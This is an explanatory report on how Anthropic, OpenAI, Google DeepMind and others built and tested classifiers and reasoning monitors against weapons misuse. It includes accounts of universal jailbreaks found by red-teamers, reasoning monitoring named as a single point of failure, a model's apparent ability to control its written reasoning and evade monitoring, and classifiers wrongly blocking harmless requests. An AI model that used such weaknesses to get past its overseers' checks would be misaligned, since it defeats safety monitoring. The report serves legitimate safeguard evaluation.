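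Anthropic had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for dropping a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had added a higher weapons threshold to its policy on 31 March 2025 and had tested both models against it. This does not settle the complaint about timing, because the threshold appeared less than eight weeks before the launch and the original deadline fell during training.

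The split release also meant that a user blocked by the classifiers on Opus 4 could ask the same question of Sonnet 4, a weaker model that had refusal training and general misuse detection but not the ASL-3 classifiers. This is consistent with a policy based on uplift, if the evidence for Sonnet 4 was right. Sonnet 4 was still Anthropic's most capable model under ASL-2 in February 2026, according to the company's *Risk Report*.

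### Biological weapons first

Although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons, Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to its report on the activation and said it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. The main text of its public announcement described classifiers trained on "CBRN-related prompts", so readers who skipped the notes could have assumed wider coverage.

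Anthropic's tests of dangerous ability also concentrated on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results. Anthropic mentioned "some mitigations" for chemical risks without describing them. Someone who asked Opus 4 about chemical weapons in May 2025 would therefore have faced these mitigations and the model's refusal training, but no ASL-3 classifier. The gap is surprising because the public challenge three months earlier had tested classifiers for chemical weapons.

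Anthropic seems to have extended the classifiers to chemical weapons by February 2026. In its risk report that month, it treated chemical and biological weapons as one category and listed real-time classifiers among the protections against them. This does not prove that the classifiers blocked chemical requests as thoroughly as biological ones, or show when Anthropic made the change.

### The safeguards around the classifiers

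Anthropic activated several other safeguards alongside the classifiers because it expected people to find ways around the classifiers. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, detect them when someone found one, and use what it learned to fix the system. According to the announcement, Anthropic did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons.

Anthropic looked for jailbreaks through offline monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. Before the launch, it ran a bounty through HackerOne with the new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then moved the programme to Opus 4 and kept it running, still by invitation only. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Successful participants in the earlier public challenge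 had averaged 50 hours, at which the top reward would be $520 an hour.

The bounty also let Anthropic check whether its offline monitoring detected participants who were known to be trying to get past the classifiers. Anthropic hired outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. If the firms found that universal jailbreaks sold for more than the bounty paid, Anthropic planned to consider raising the rewards, since anyone who found one would otherwise have a financial reason to sell it.

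Anthropic limited exemptions from the classifiers to organisations it had an established relationship with, and it could restore the classifiers if a customer misused the exemption or went beyond its scope. An attacker who stole a key from an exempt laboratory could avoid the classifiers altogether, so the outside firms paid special attention to exempt organisations.

Anthropic's safeguards also had to cover customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services. The company said its real-time classifiers and exemption rules were the same on every platform, while offline monitoring and rapid repairs had some technical differences. Anthropic also protected the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers.

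Anthropic said that it had reduced false positives significantly since the research stage and that the classifiers added only "moderate" computing costs, but it gave no numbers for either.

### Tests before release

Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of questions before the launch. It counted a question as blocked if the system stopped either the prompt or the answer.

| Test set | Contents | Blocked |
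|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Expert virology questions, without some clearly hazardous material | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Transformed prompts | 10,000 versions of 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known jailbreak methods | 99.7% |
| Earlier bounty attacks | Attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer | 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier system |

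The scores on WMDP and VCT measure how much of the biology near forbidden topics the classifiers block. Both sets leave out the most hazardous questions, and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them, so the low scores do not mean that the classifiers missed a third of dangerous requests. A higher score is not necessarily better, because a working virologist might ask some of the blocked questions.

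The uplift trial was closer to the threat, and the classifiers blocked everything from it. If its participants used a model without safeguards, as in the trial described above, they had no reason to disguise what they wanted, so the 100% block rate is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle deception. Anthropic reports a similar result in the system card for simple, direct requests across many kinds of misuse. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of them, and the ASL-3 safeguards raised this to 98.76%. The safeguards blocked every harmful biology answer the model gave in that test, and the remaining failures concerned other subjects.

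Anthropic made the transformed prompts by disguising 25 questions written by a biology expert, using jailbreak methods it already knew. It left out versions too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. The robustness tests used answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they did not measure how well Opus 4 could follow a disguised request.

About 30 of the 10,000 versions got through. Anthropic did not publish how these failures were distributed across methods, so it is unclear how reassuring the result is. If the set consisted of 400 methods, each applied once to every question, a single method that worked on all 25 questions would account for only 0.25% of the set. A universal jailbreak would therefore be compatible with a score of 99.7%. If the failures were spread over many methods, none of them would be close to universal.

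The last test took attacks recorded during the bounty on an early version of the classifiers and replayed them against the new system. The share that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. The earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of attack without a universal jailbreak of the kind Anthropic was looking for, so the company could argue that the new one was at least as strong. But the attackers had not written these attacks to defeat the new system.

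Live red-teaming, including the bounty, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said that most of them produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model, although this varied, and that it had found a fix for each one. Its safeguards report does not include the number of participants or hours for the bounty on the new classifiers, so the bounty is hard to compare with the public challenge, for which Anthropic published both.

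A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still produce answers too poor to be useful, so Anthropic examined one jailbreak more closely. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had internet search tools, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the group with only the internet, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both.

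The guarded group had three days, because of early technical problems, while the others had two. The trial is good evidence that this jailbreak made the model less useful. With eight people in a group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage over the internet, and the technical problems may have hindered the guarded group despite the extra day. Anthropic warned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

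### Rapid response

Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks by quickly retraining the classifiers. Its main technique, "jailbreak proliferation", uses a language model to write many variations on a reported attack as training data for the classifiers. To test it, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from previous red-teaming into two halves by date. It generated variations on the earlier half, retrained a classifier on them and measured how many attacks in the later half succeeded. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

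Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although deploying it could add days. These times fit the standard Anthropic had suggested in 2023, which was to make repairs within half the time a weapons project takes. For a two-month project, that is about 30 days, and Anthropic expected to make many repairs within ten.

Dividing the prompts by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because developers also have to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But the same group wrote both sets of prompts, and many of them probably kept refining the same ideas. Anthropic acknowledged that the technique works less well on attacks unlike earlier ones, and it expected some future attack methods to need entirely different defences.

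The same round of retraining raised the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic's remedy of adding harmless biology to the training data would have to work repeatedly, because the company intended to keep repairing the classifiers as long as people attacked them.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

Anthropic interpreted "robust" protection in its policy to mean identifying the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and putting significant obstacles in their way. It set no numerical target, arguing that there are no real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk.

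Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring defence against unlikely threats or complete effectiveness against the likely ones. It rejected both readings because the policy already provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if every defence had to be perfect. It also argued that the standard was meant to end the situation in 2023, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

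The argument against requiring perfect protection is sound, but "significant obstacles" can still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance of success. One of the policy's own criteria is stricter than that, though it doesn't require perfection. Red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. To meet this criterion, Anthropic relied on the tests above and on the public challenge, which had involved larger classifiers and a different kind of weapon.

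Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might still get help. It regarded a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important, and estimated that an effective one would be available 10 to 20% of the time or less, which is about 37 to 73 days a year. It published no calculation for this estimate. If each jailbreak took five days to fix, a new public one could appear every 25 to 50 days and availability would still be within the estimate.

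The protection this gives depends on Anthropic's assumption that attackers need help over weeks or months. During a 60-day project, a jailbreak would be available for six to twelve days, so a novice who needed advice whenever an experiment failed would spend most of the project without it. Someone who could save up questions would lose much less, because dozens can be asked in a single day. Anyone who used a public jailbreak would also risk discovery by the offline monitors, and Anthropic expected most jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse.

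Anthropic gave other reasons to expect public jailbreaks to be rare. The classifiers block only a narrow range of subjects, so most users have no reason to attack them, and legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption. Anthropic also expected each repair to give some protection against new kinds of attack. If jailbreaks proved much more common than predicted, it said it would very likely notice and could consider more burdensome measures. It considered any period when the output classifiers failed and the chatbot kept answering somewhat worse than a public jailbreak, and expected such failures to be rare.

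Anthropic considered the other six routes unlikely. An attacker might discover a private jailbreak, buy one, misuse an exemption, steal the model, use a copy that someone else had stolen, or piece together an answer by asking questions that seemed harmless. For private jailbreaks, the company relied on bounty hunters and other researchers finding the same weakness first. That is plausible when many people are searching, but they must keep searching and report what they find.

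### Outside tests and criticism

Outsiders challenged the safeguards almost immediately. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, reported that FAR AI, a safety research organisation, had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. Each of the four successful participants in the public challenge had needed at least 33 hours. The commentary also reported that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, had defeated at least some of the basic restrictions on the first day.

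After describing the FAR AI result, the commentary cited Anthropic's statement that the new measures at first applied only to biological weapons. A jailbreak that yields information about another kind of weapon therefore does not show that the biological classifiers failed, though it does show that the CBRN label was a poor guide to what the system would block. If the jailbreak also worked on biological questions, it would be direct evidence against Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks had become hard to find.

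Three months later, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave a more favourable assessment in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He noted that companies had previously defended their releases by saying that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and that several now relied on safeguards. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their protections against misuse were "pretty robust", but that neither had made a complete and valid safety case, meaning an argument that the system is safe even if the model is dangerous. He also said that some companies' measures seemed adequate when enabled, but that outsiders could not tell whether they were always on.

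One reader's experience suggests that false positives could occur well outside biology. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's article, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring", and the chat closed. He guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biological filter. The cause is unconfirmed, but one would expect this kind of mistake from a classifier that reacts to biological vocabulary.

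Stein-Perlman's sharper criticism was about theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company made it because it could not meet the old standard, though he offered no direct evidence for this. He argued that the exclusion probably applied to many employees, and that outside hackers could often get in by compromising one of them.

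## OpenAI's biology monitors, from o3 to ChatGPT agent and its successors

In April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI added an automated monitor for biological and chemical risks to two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's own rules did not require the monitor because it had rated both models below High capability. It had been running such a system for three months when it first treated a product as High capability in July.

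### The monitor on o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes the safeguard as a reasoning monitor that can block a model's responses. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can consider what a response would help someone do. Anthropic's classifiers gave a score without this step. Reasoning is slower and more expensive, but it suits dual-use questions.

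OpenAI had found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered that risk limited because experts already know a great deal, but it thought its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. It expected them to reach that point soon and was investing more in safeguards to prepare.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe during about 1,000 hours of work. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true recall for such conversations could be between about 97% and 99.5%.

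OpenAI acknowledged that its simulation did not include attackers who try a different approach after the monitor blocks them. The company relied on human monitoring to deal with such attackers. In Anthropic's invited test, by contrast, participants had two months to adjust to the classifiers. OpenAI's test also contained only unsafe conversations, so it could not measure false positives, and a monitor that blocked every conversation would have scored 100%.

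On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on o3 and many of its other models. Running them on real traffic had helped OpenAI improve the technology and fix problems in its human review procedures. Anthropic had given a similar reason for protecting Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed the protection.

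In the announcement, OpenAI also said that red-teaming in biology is difficult because most people who are good at defeating safeguards cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience attacking AI models. OpenAI recruited people from both groups and paired them for its most sophisticated tests.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse websites, carry out long research tasks and run code. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that each recent model had improved only a little on the one before, but that several such improvements could together carry a model over the threshold, even if none looked important on its own.

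The test results were mixed. With its refusal training removed, the agent did no better than earlier models on questions about failed virology experiments. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert score of 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found it about as capable as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few to measure the difference precisely, but one would expect a model built for research to do better on these tasks.

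OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use the unrestricted agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. Since the High threshold concerns novices, this does not show that the agent had crossed it. But the specialists also warned about resourceful, persistent novices, and the help the agent could give them is hard to measure in short tests.

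### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI built its safeguards around a threat model developed with outside biosecurity experts. They mapped the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known virus and identified the points where an AI model would help most. The threat model covers help to novices, which defines High capability, and help to experts, which the advisers considered an additional danger. Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

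OpenAI drew on this work to develop a taxonomy that sorts biological content by risk. It used the same categories to train the model and build the monitors around it.

| Category | What it covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with weapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refused for everyone |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent, even for a purpose such as a vaccine | No detailed, actionable help for the public, but available to vetted customers under a planned access programme |
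| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Allowed |

Two models check the content against this taxonomy in real time. A fast topic classifier flags content about biology. A slower reasoning monitor then determines which category the response belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, so it is both an input and an output classifier. OpenAI states that it covers all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. Checking the tool calls matters because an agent can bring in website material that the user never typed.

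The topic classifier makes it practical to use a reasoning model on live traffic. OpenAI does not say how much of its traffic concerns biology, but if the share were 2%, the classifier's reported accuracy would mean sending about 2.6% of all content to the reasoning monitor. The rest would need only the fast check. If the classifier sends on a cooking question by mistake, the monitor will probably clear it, and the error wastes only a little computing time. Missing a biology question is more serious, because the monitor then never examines it.

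Because users can watch the agent work, prohibited information can appear briefly in a summary of its reasoning or in the display of its actions before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI judged that these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

OpenAI supplements the monitors with account bans and tries to stop banned people from returning under another account. It tested this enforcement process by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through it. The system queued every red-teamer active on those days for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts.

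### How much the two tiers catch

OpenAI tested the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor separately, on very different material.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Any biology | High-risk dual-use or weapons content |
| Test material | A sample resembling real traffic | Deliberately difficult biology conversations |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
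| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| Wrongly flagged for every 100 items it should catch | About 34 | About 46 |

The reasoning monitor flags about 84 of every 100 harmful items in its test set. Its precision is 0.647, so for every 84 harmful items it flags, it also flags about 46 harmless ones. OpenAI said that it had deliberately favoured recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

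The recall of 83.8% does not show a decline from the 98.7% for the monitor on o3, because the newer test set was harder. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The precision figure is also hard to apply to ordinary use, where harmful requests are far rarer than in the test set but most harmless ones are much easier to recognise.

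Multiplying the two recalls (0.960 × 0.838) suggests that the whole system catches about 80% of harmful content. This assumes that the two models fail independently, which is doubtful because wording that hides a request's purpose may also hide its subject. However, the assumption makes little difference to the estimate. If both recalls applied to the same harmful items, the topic classifier would miss 4.0% of them and the reasoning monitor 16.2%, so the system would catch between 79.8% (if those failures never overlapped) and 83.8% (if they overlapped completely).

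The difference in test material matters more, because the topic classifier's 96% is its recall for all biology, most of which is presumably harmless and undisguised. Its recall for deliberately disguised requests could be much lower, and the reasoning monitor cannot catch requests that the classifier does not pass to it. The estimate could also be too low, because the system checks each exchange at several points and the monitor's test set was unusually hard.

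The chatbot also refuses harmful requests itself. Experienced red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields wrote prompts to extract prohibited information. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of them without help from the monitors, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. If the monitors then caught 80% of the unsafe responses, about 2.4% of these prompts would succeed. The true share could well be higher, because a prompt that gets past the chatbot is more likely than average to get past the monitors.

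### Attacks by outside testers

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked an early version of the complete system. They submitted 179 results, including 110 conversations they considered unsafe and 25 complaints that the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, the company either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

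FAR.AI, which had reportedly found a universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4 within six hours, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the defences. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also identified a structural weakness in the system, which depended heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat most of the protection at once. FAR.AI still thought checking the reasoning was better than checking only the answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the agent has interpreted the task.

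The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the system more deeply. It began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and over four rounds of testing and repair it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card it had not yet given AISI the updated system for further testing, so AISI had not confirmed OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

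AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it had access to unreleased prototypes, models with some restrictions removed, internal policy documents and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. With this access, AISI could see why an attack had failed and adjust it, so its seven successes are less alarming than they would be from outsiders. But the access also makes the test more useful, because an attacker with enough time may eventually find the same weaknesses without that access.

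The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, by which time AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the problems were in the classifiers, which OpenAI retrained. Others were in how the product was put together, which let prohibited content enter or leave unchecked. Measuring a classifier's recall cannot reveal these faults, because the classifier never receives the content. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful for this reason.

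According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. The protection therefore depends on bans as well as blocking, and on how well OpenAI can recognise a banned person who returns with a new account.

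### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help people without training in biology. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in other scientific and technical fields and gave them at least a day to get used to the agent. Each person then took two one-hour quizzes about creating dangerous biological agents, one with search engines and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent.

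| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second agent | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between average scores. It tested whether the effect was greater than that threshold and obtained p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 mean that the observed differences were well below the threshold, so the study is fairly good evidence against a large effect.

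The results are much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. On the first quiz, people with ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher. If the groups were independent, the published margins would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, and a 15-point gain would have raised the average score by a third. On the second quiz, the same assumption gives a range from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11.

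Unlike Anthropic's small trial of a jailbreak, the study had no group that used the model without its safeguards, so it can't show whether the safeguards prevented uplift or the agent would have given novices little help even without them.

OpenAI considered the risk that someone might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them into something dangerous. It judged this risk to be low because the novices had gained little on the quiz. The quiz results could not show this, because the novices had only an hour for each quiz, while OpenAI's own threat model concerns people who keep trying for weeks or months.

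### Whether the evidence was enough

OpenAI claimed in the system card that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. It also accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, bans would discourage people from looking, and a bug bounty and a rapid repair process would deal with those that became public. The evidence supports only this more modest argument, which is close to Anthropic's case for Opus 4.

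Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI had not made a complete safety case. OpenAI says material is missing because the system card only summarises an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group read the full report before it approved the safeguards. Outsiders have only the summary, so they cannot tell whether the full argument has the same gaps.

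OpenAI says its monitors cover all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. If so, that answers his other complaint, about whether safeguards were always on, at least for that product. The question became harder to answer when OpenAI began selling a High model to other companies.

### GPT-5 and the move to the API

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and treated its main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High on the same precautionary basis as ChatGPT agent. SecureBio found that the model performed about as well in biology as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. The later designation therefore seems to reflect greater caution at least as much as greater ability.

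OpenAI kept the same two-tier design and taxonomy for GPT-5. It extended the monitors to all traffic on gpt-5-thinking, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini and the more powerful "pro" version of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main, another model in the family, among the monitored models.

With its safeguards in place, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's more elaborate tests, which require a model to carry out a task or write a long plan. It refused few if any questions in SecureBio's standard sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which it scored 41.4% and human experts averaged 22.6%. Three months earlier, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked 72.3% of a version of the same test. This suggests that OpenAI allowed far more expert-level virology than Anthropic did, but the comparison is not conclusive, because OpenAI does not say whether its monitors were running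 during SecureBio's tests, and Anthropic counted blocks by its whole system.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build a model into their own products. In ChatGPT, OpenAI knows which account sent a message. In an API, it may see only the company that runs the product, so one malicious user can hide among thousands of ordinary ones, and banning the company would punish them all. (With an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, it cannot monitor users at all.)

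OpenAI's solution was a new data field that let a company give each of its users a separate identifier. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the company use the field, and it could withdraw access from a company that declined. With these identifiers, OpenAI could hold back a suspicious user's answers until the monitor had cleared them, interrupt an answer while the model was writing it, or ban only that user. OpenAI could also require the companies themselves to provide payment details or proof of identity.

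Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not store their data. OpenAI still screens the answers they receive for biological and chemical risks and can act on what it finds, without keeping copies. The screening closes a loophole, though the lack of copies must make a slow search through past conversations harder.

These rules leave it unclear when the check takes place for an ordinary API user. OpenAI states that its monitors run on all traffic, but says only that it "may" hold back or interrupt answers in particular cases. If a check finishes after the user has read the answer, OpenAI can use the result to justify a ban, but the information has already been disclosed.

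### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the precautionary approach was still in place more than a year later. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but noted that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change that conclusion. Astra reached the higher Critical level only in cybersecurity. A model would reach Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process on its own. Astra scored below the limits on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level, though the company called several of those limits preliminary.

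Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for High capability. OpenAI thought two of these might have become too easy to be informative.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Specialist practical knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
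| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Safeguards can make a model's dangerous capabilities harder to measure, as the 60-question test of specialist practical knowledge shows. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that it declined to answer fully. OpenAI counts all 16 as correct to get an upper bound, which raises the score above the warning level. The score is also above that level if the 16 questions are excluded, at 38 out of 44, or about 86%, but that figure would overstate Astra's knowledge if it declined the questions it would have found hardest.

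Much of the new work on safeguards went into the model. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers and reported that it resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests left out the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits, across a wider range of dual-use subjects, to users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. Vetted scientists were meant to get more help than ordinary users, and flagged users can now get less.

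For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added activation classifiers, which work from a model's internal signals. It describes them as protection against cyber abuse and does not say that it uses them for biology.

Astra also raises a new concern about monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning. AISI found that Astra had much more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, and that this and other abilities could let it evade monitoring. AISI did not test whether it would. OpenAI's experiments dealt with a model that hides its misbehaviour, not with biology. But FAR.AI had already identified heavy reliance on this kind of monitoring as a possible single point of failure in ChatGPT agent.

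### Chemical weapons

OpenAI's High designation has always covered both biology and chemistry, but its published safeguards are much more specific about biology. The company described the o3 monitor as protection against both risks. The topic classifier for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, however, checks only whether content concerns biology, and every category in the taxonomy is biological. On that description, a purely chemical question would never reach the reasoning monitor. The chatbot's refusal training and OpenAI's general enforcement against misuse would still apply, and the screening of API customers who store no data explicitly includes chemical risks.

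Neither of the 2025 system cards mentions a separate classifier for chemistry, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has added one since. OpenAI's tests of o3 and Astra also concentrated on biology, and it used the results to rate each model's ability in both biology and chemistry.

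## Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as later adopters

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and xAI, which develops Grok, reported new protections against weapons misuse in August 2025, within five weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent. Neither company said its model had crossed a capability threshold. xAI said it used classifiers, which it calls filters, and later published some of their error rates. Google disclosed much less. Meta began offering its Llama Guard classifier as an optional tool in 2023. It offers its 2026 Muse Spark models as a hosted service, so it can now enforce such checks itself.

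### Google's early-warning level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that follows several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the "alert threshold" for CBRN weapons. This threshold is an early-warning level below Google's capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. A model reaches the first critical capability level for CBRN weapons if it can significantly help someone with few resources carry out dual-use scientific procedures, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google compares this person with one who has no generative AI.

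Google needs an alert level below the critical level because it tests its models only at intervals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that an alert flags a model that may reach the critical level before the next assessment. If dangerous ability could be measured on a scale where the critical level was 100, and models gained at most 15 points between assessments, an alert at 85 would ensure that no model crossed the critical level without warning. Google has no such scale for weapons and relies largely on expert judgement, so the size of its safety margin is unclear.

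A model can reach Google's alert threshold without reaching the critical level, as Google had already concluded about Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks. With Deep Think and CBRN weapons, Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. The company said it needed to study the question further and added safeguards as a precaution, which put Deep Think in much the same position as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

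The decision rested mainly on the opinions of 15 experts, eight from inside Google and seven from outside. They worked through attack scenarios as someone with few resources, then estimated how much the model would improve the chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Outside testers reported in interim results that the model sometimes gave specific, usable technical help, but also made errors that only an expert would notice.

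Google did not publish the experts' estimates or say how large an uplift would have set off the alert. Anthropic had published its uplift figures for Claude Opus 4 and the limits it compared them with, so readers could see how close the figures were to those limits.

### What Google disclosed about its safeguards

Google described its main protection for Deep Think as "model-level and system-level interventions" that stop the model from giving dangerous answers. Refusal training would be a model-level intervention and a classifier would naturally count as a system-level one, but Google did not say which interventions it used. A general list of protections against all kinds of harmful content also mentions "safety filtering". Stein-Perlman wrote that Google does use classifiers, but complained that the company had not said whether they blocked harmful answers or how well they worked.

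Google said it supports these interventions with an automated system that reviews past usage and flags possible misuse. People, including weapons specialists, then read the flagged conversations, and Google can disable the accounts of serious offenders. It also limits how many requests a user can make. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google assumes that building a weapon would take a long time and many exchanges with the model, which would give Google more chances to notice the attempt.

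Red teams tested the safeguards against universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks for single questions. Google wrote an internal safety case based partly on their results, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before the launch. Google did not publish it or any figures from the red-teaming, so outsiders don't know how many attacks succeeded.

The only published figure that bears on false positives is Deep Think's score on an automated test of following instructions while staying safe, which was 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google also acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. Because the test was not specific to biology and the drop could have come from the model's training, the figure is weak evidence of how often any classifier blocks harmless requests.

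Google mentioned input filters more explicitly in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It said its protections "may include" measures such as "query filters that guide the model's responses to certain inputs" and "filtering and processing of inputs". This is the clearest sign of an input classifier in either document, but the word "may" leaves some doubt about whether these filters guarded Gemini 3 Pro against weapons questions.

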